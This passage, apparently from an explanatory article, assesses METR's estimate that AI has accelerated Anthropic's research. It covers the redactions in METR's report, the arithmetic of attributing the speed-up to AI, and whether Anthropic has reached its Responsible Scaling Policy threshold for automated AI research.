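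Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He also writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much.

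The roadmap argument is reasonable for details of training methods but less convincing for simple totals. Anthropic could probably publish how fast its experiment compute and its spending on research agents grew, relative to the baseline period, without telling a rival how to train a better model. Those two numbers would help a lot to settle the dispute over compute, though investors and competitors would also want them.

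thezvi takes METR to be implying that the public evidence is just the part it was allowed to share, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but readers shouldn't count the hidden evidence as if they had seen it. METR itself says that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. Members of the METR team also disagreed among themselves, though most of those who worked on the project now think the pace has roughly doubled.

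METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. There are some reasons to trust it. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its staff also seem to have changed their minds in response to the data, since thezvi writes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. By contrast, Ball and the two critics he names work for Anthropic's competitors. None of this can replace the missing numbers. The 1.9-fold figure deserves more confidence than the 80% because the public can at least see roughly how METR arrived at it.

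### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

The size of the acceleration matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which means roughly two years of progress in one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. That pace seems close to the threshold, but the policy also requires AI to be the cause, so it is less clear whether Anthropic has met it.

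If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it adds 0.72 to the pace, and without it the pace would be 1.18. AI then makes research 1.9/1.18, or 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation for METR's wider range gives:

| Acceleration since the baseline | Pace without AI's 80% | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
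| 3 times | 1.40 | 2.1 times |

So Anthropic could be making two years of progress in one, with AI as the main cause, before AI doubles the speed of its research. The last column is a little too low if AI was already helping during the baseline. If overall progress is 1.9 times the baseline, AI accounts for a doubling only if progress without it would be 0.95 times the baseline. This is possible, since new ideas may be getting harder to find.

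Anthropic used the stricter comparison in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure of this than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Once models reach that point, a company has to judge acceleration from trends, surveys and code output, which are all harder to interpret.

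METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report, and KSL quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

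METR (2026) had been harsher in its May review of the previous risk report, from February, finding that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of the research itself. The August report addresses the second problem directly by comparing research with and without AI, but the comparison still depends on estimates that outsiders can't check.

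Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up rose quickly after August. According to thezvi, the estimate was at least 1.5-fold in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7-fold in the later one for Haiku 5.5. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

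Cotra's reading is defensible if the threshold compares progress with the historical pace, but premature if it requires AI alone to double the speed of research. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to the policy.
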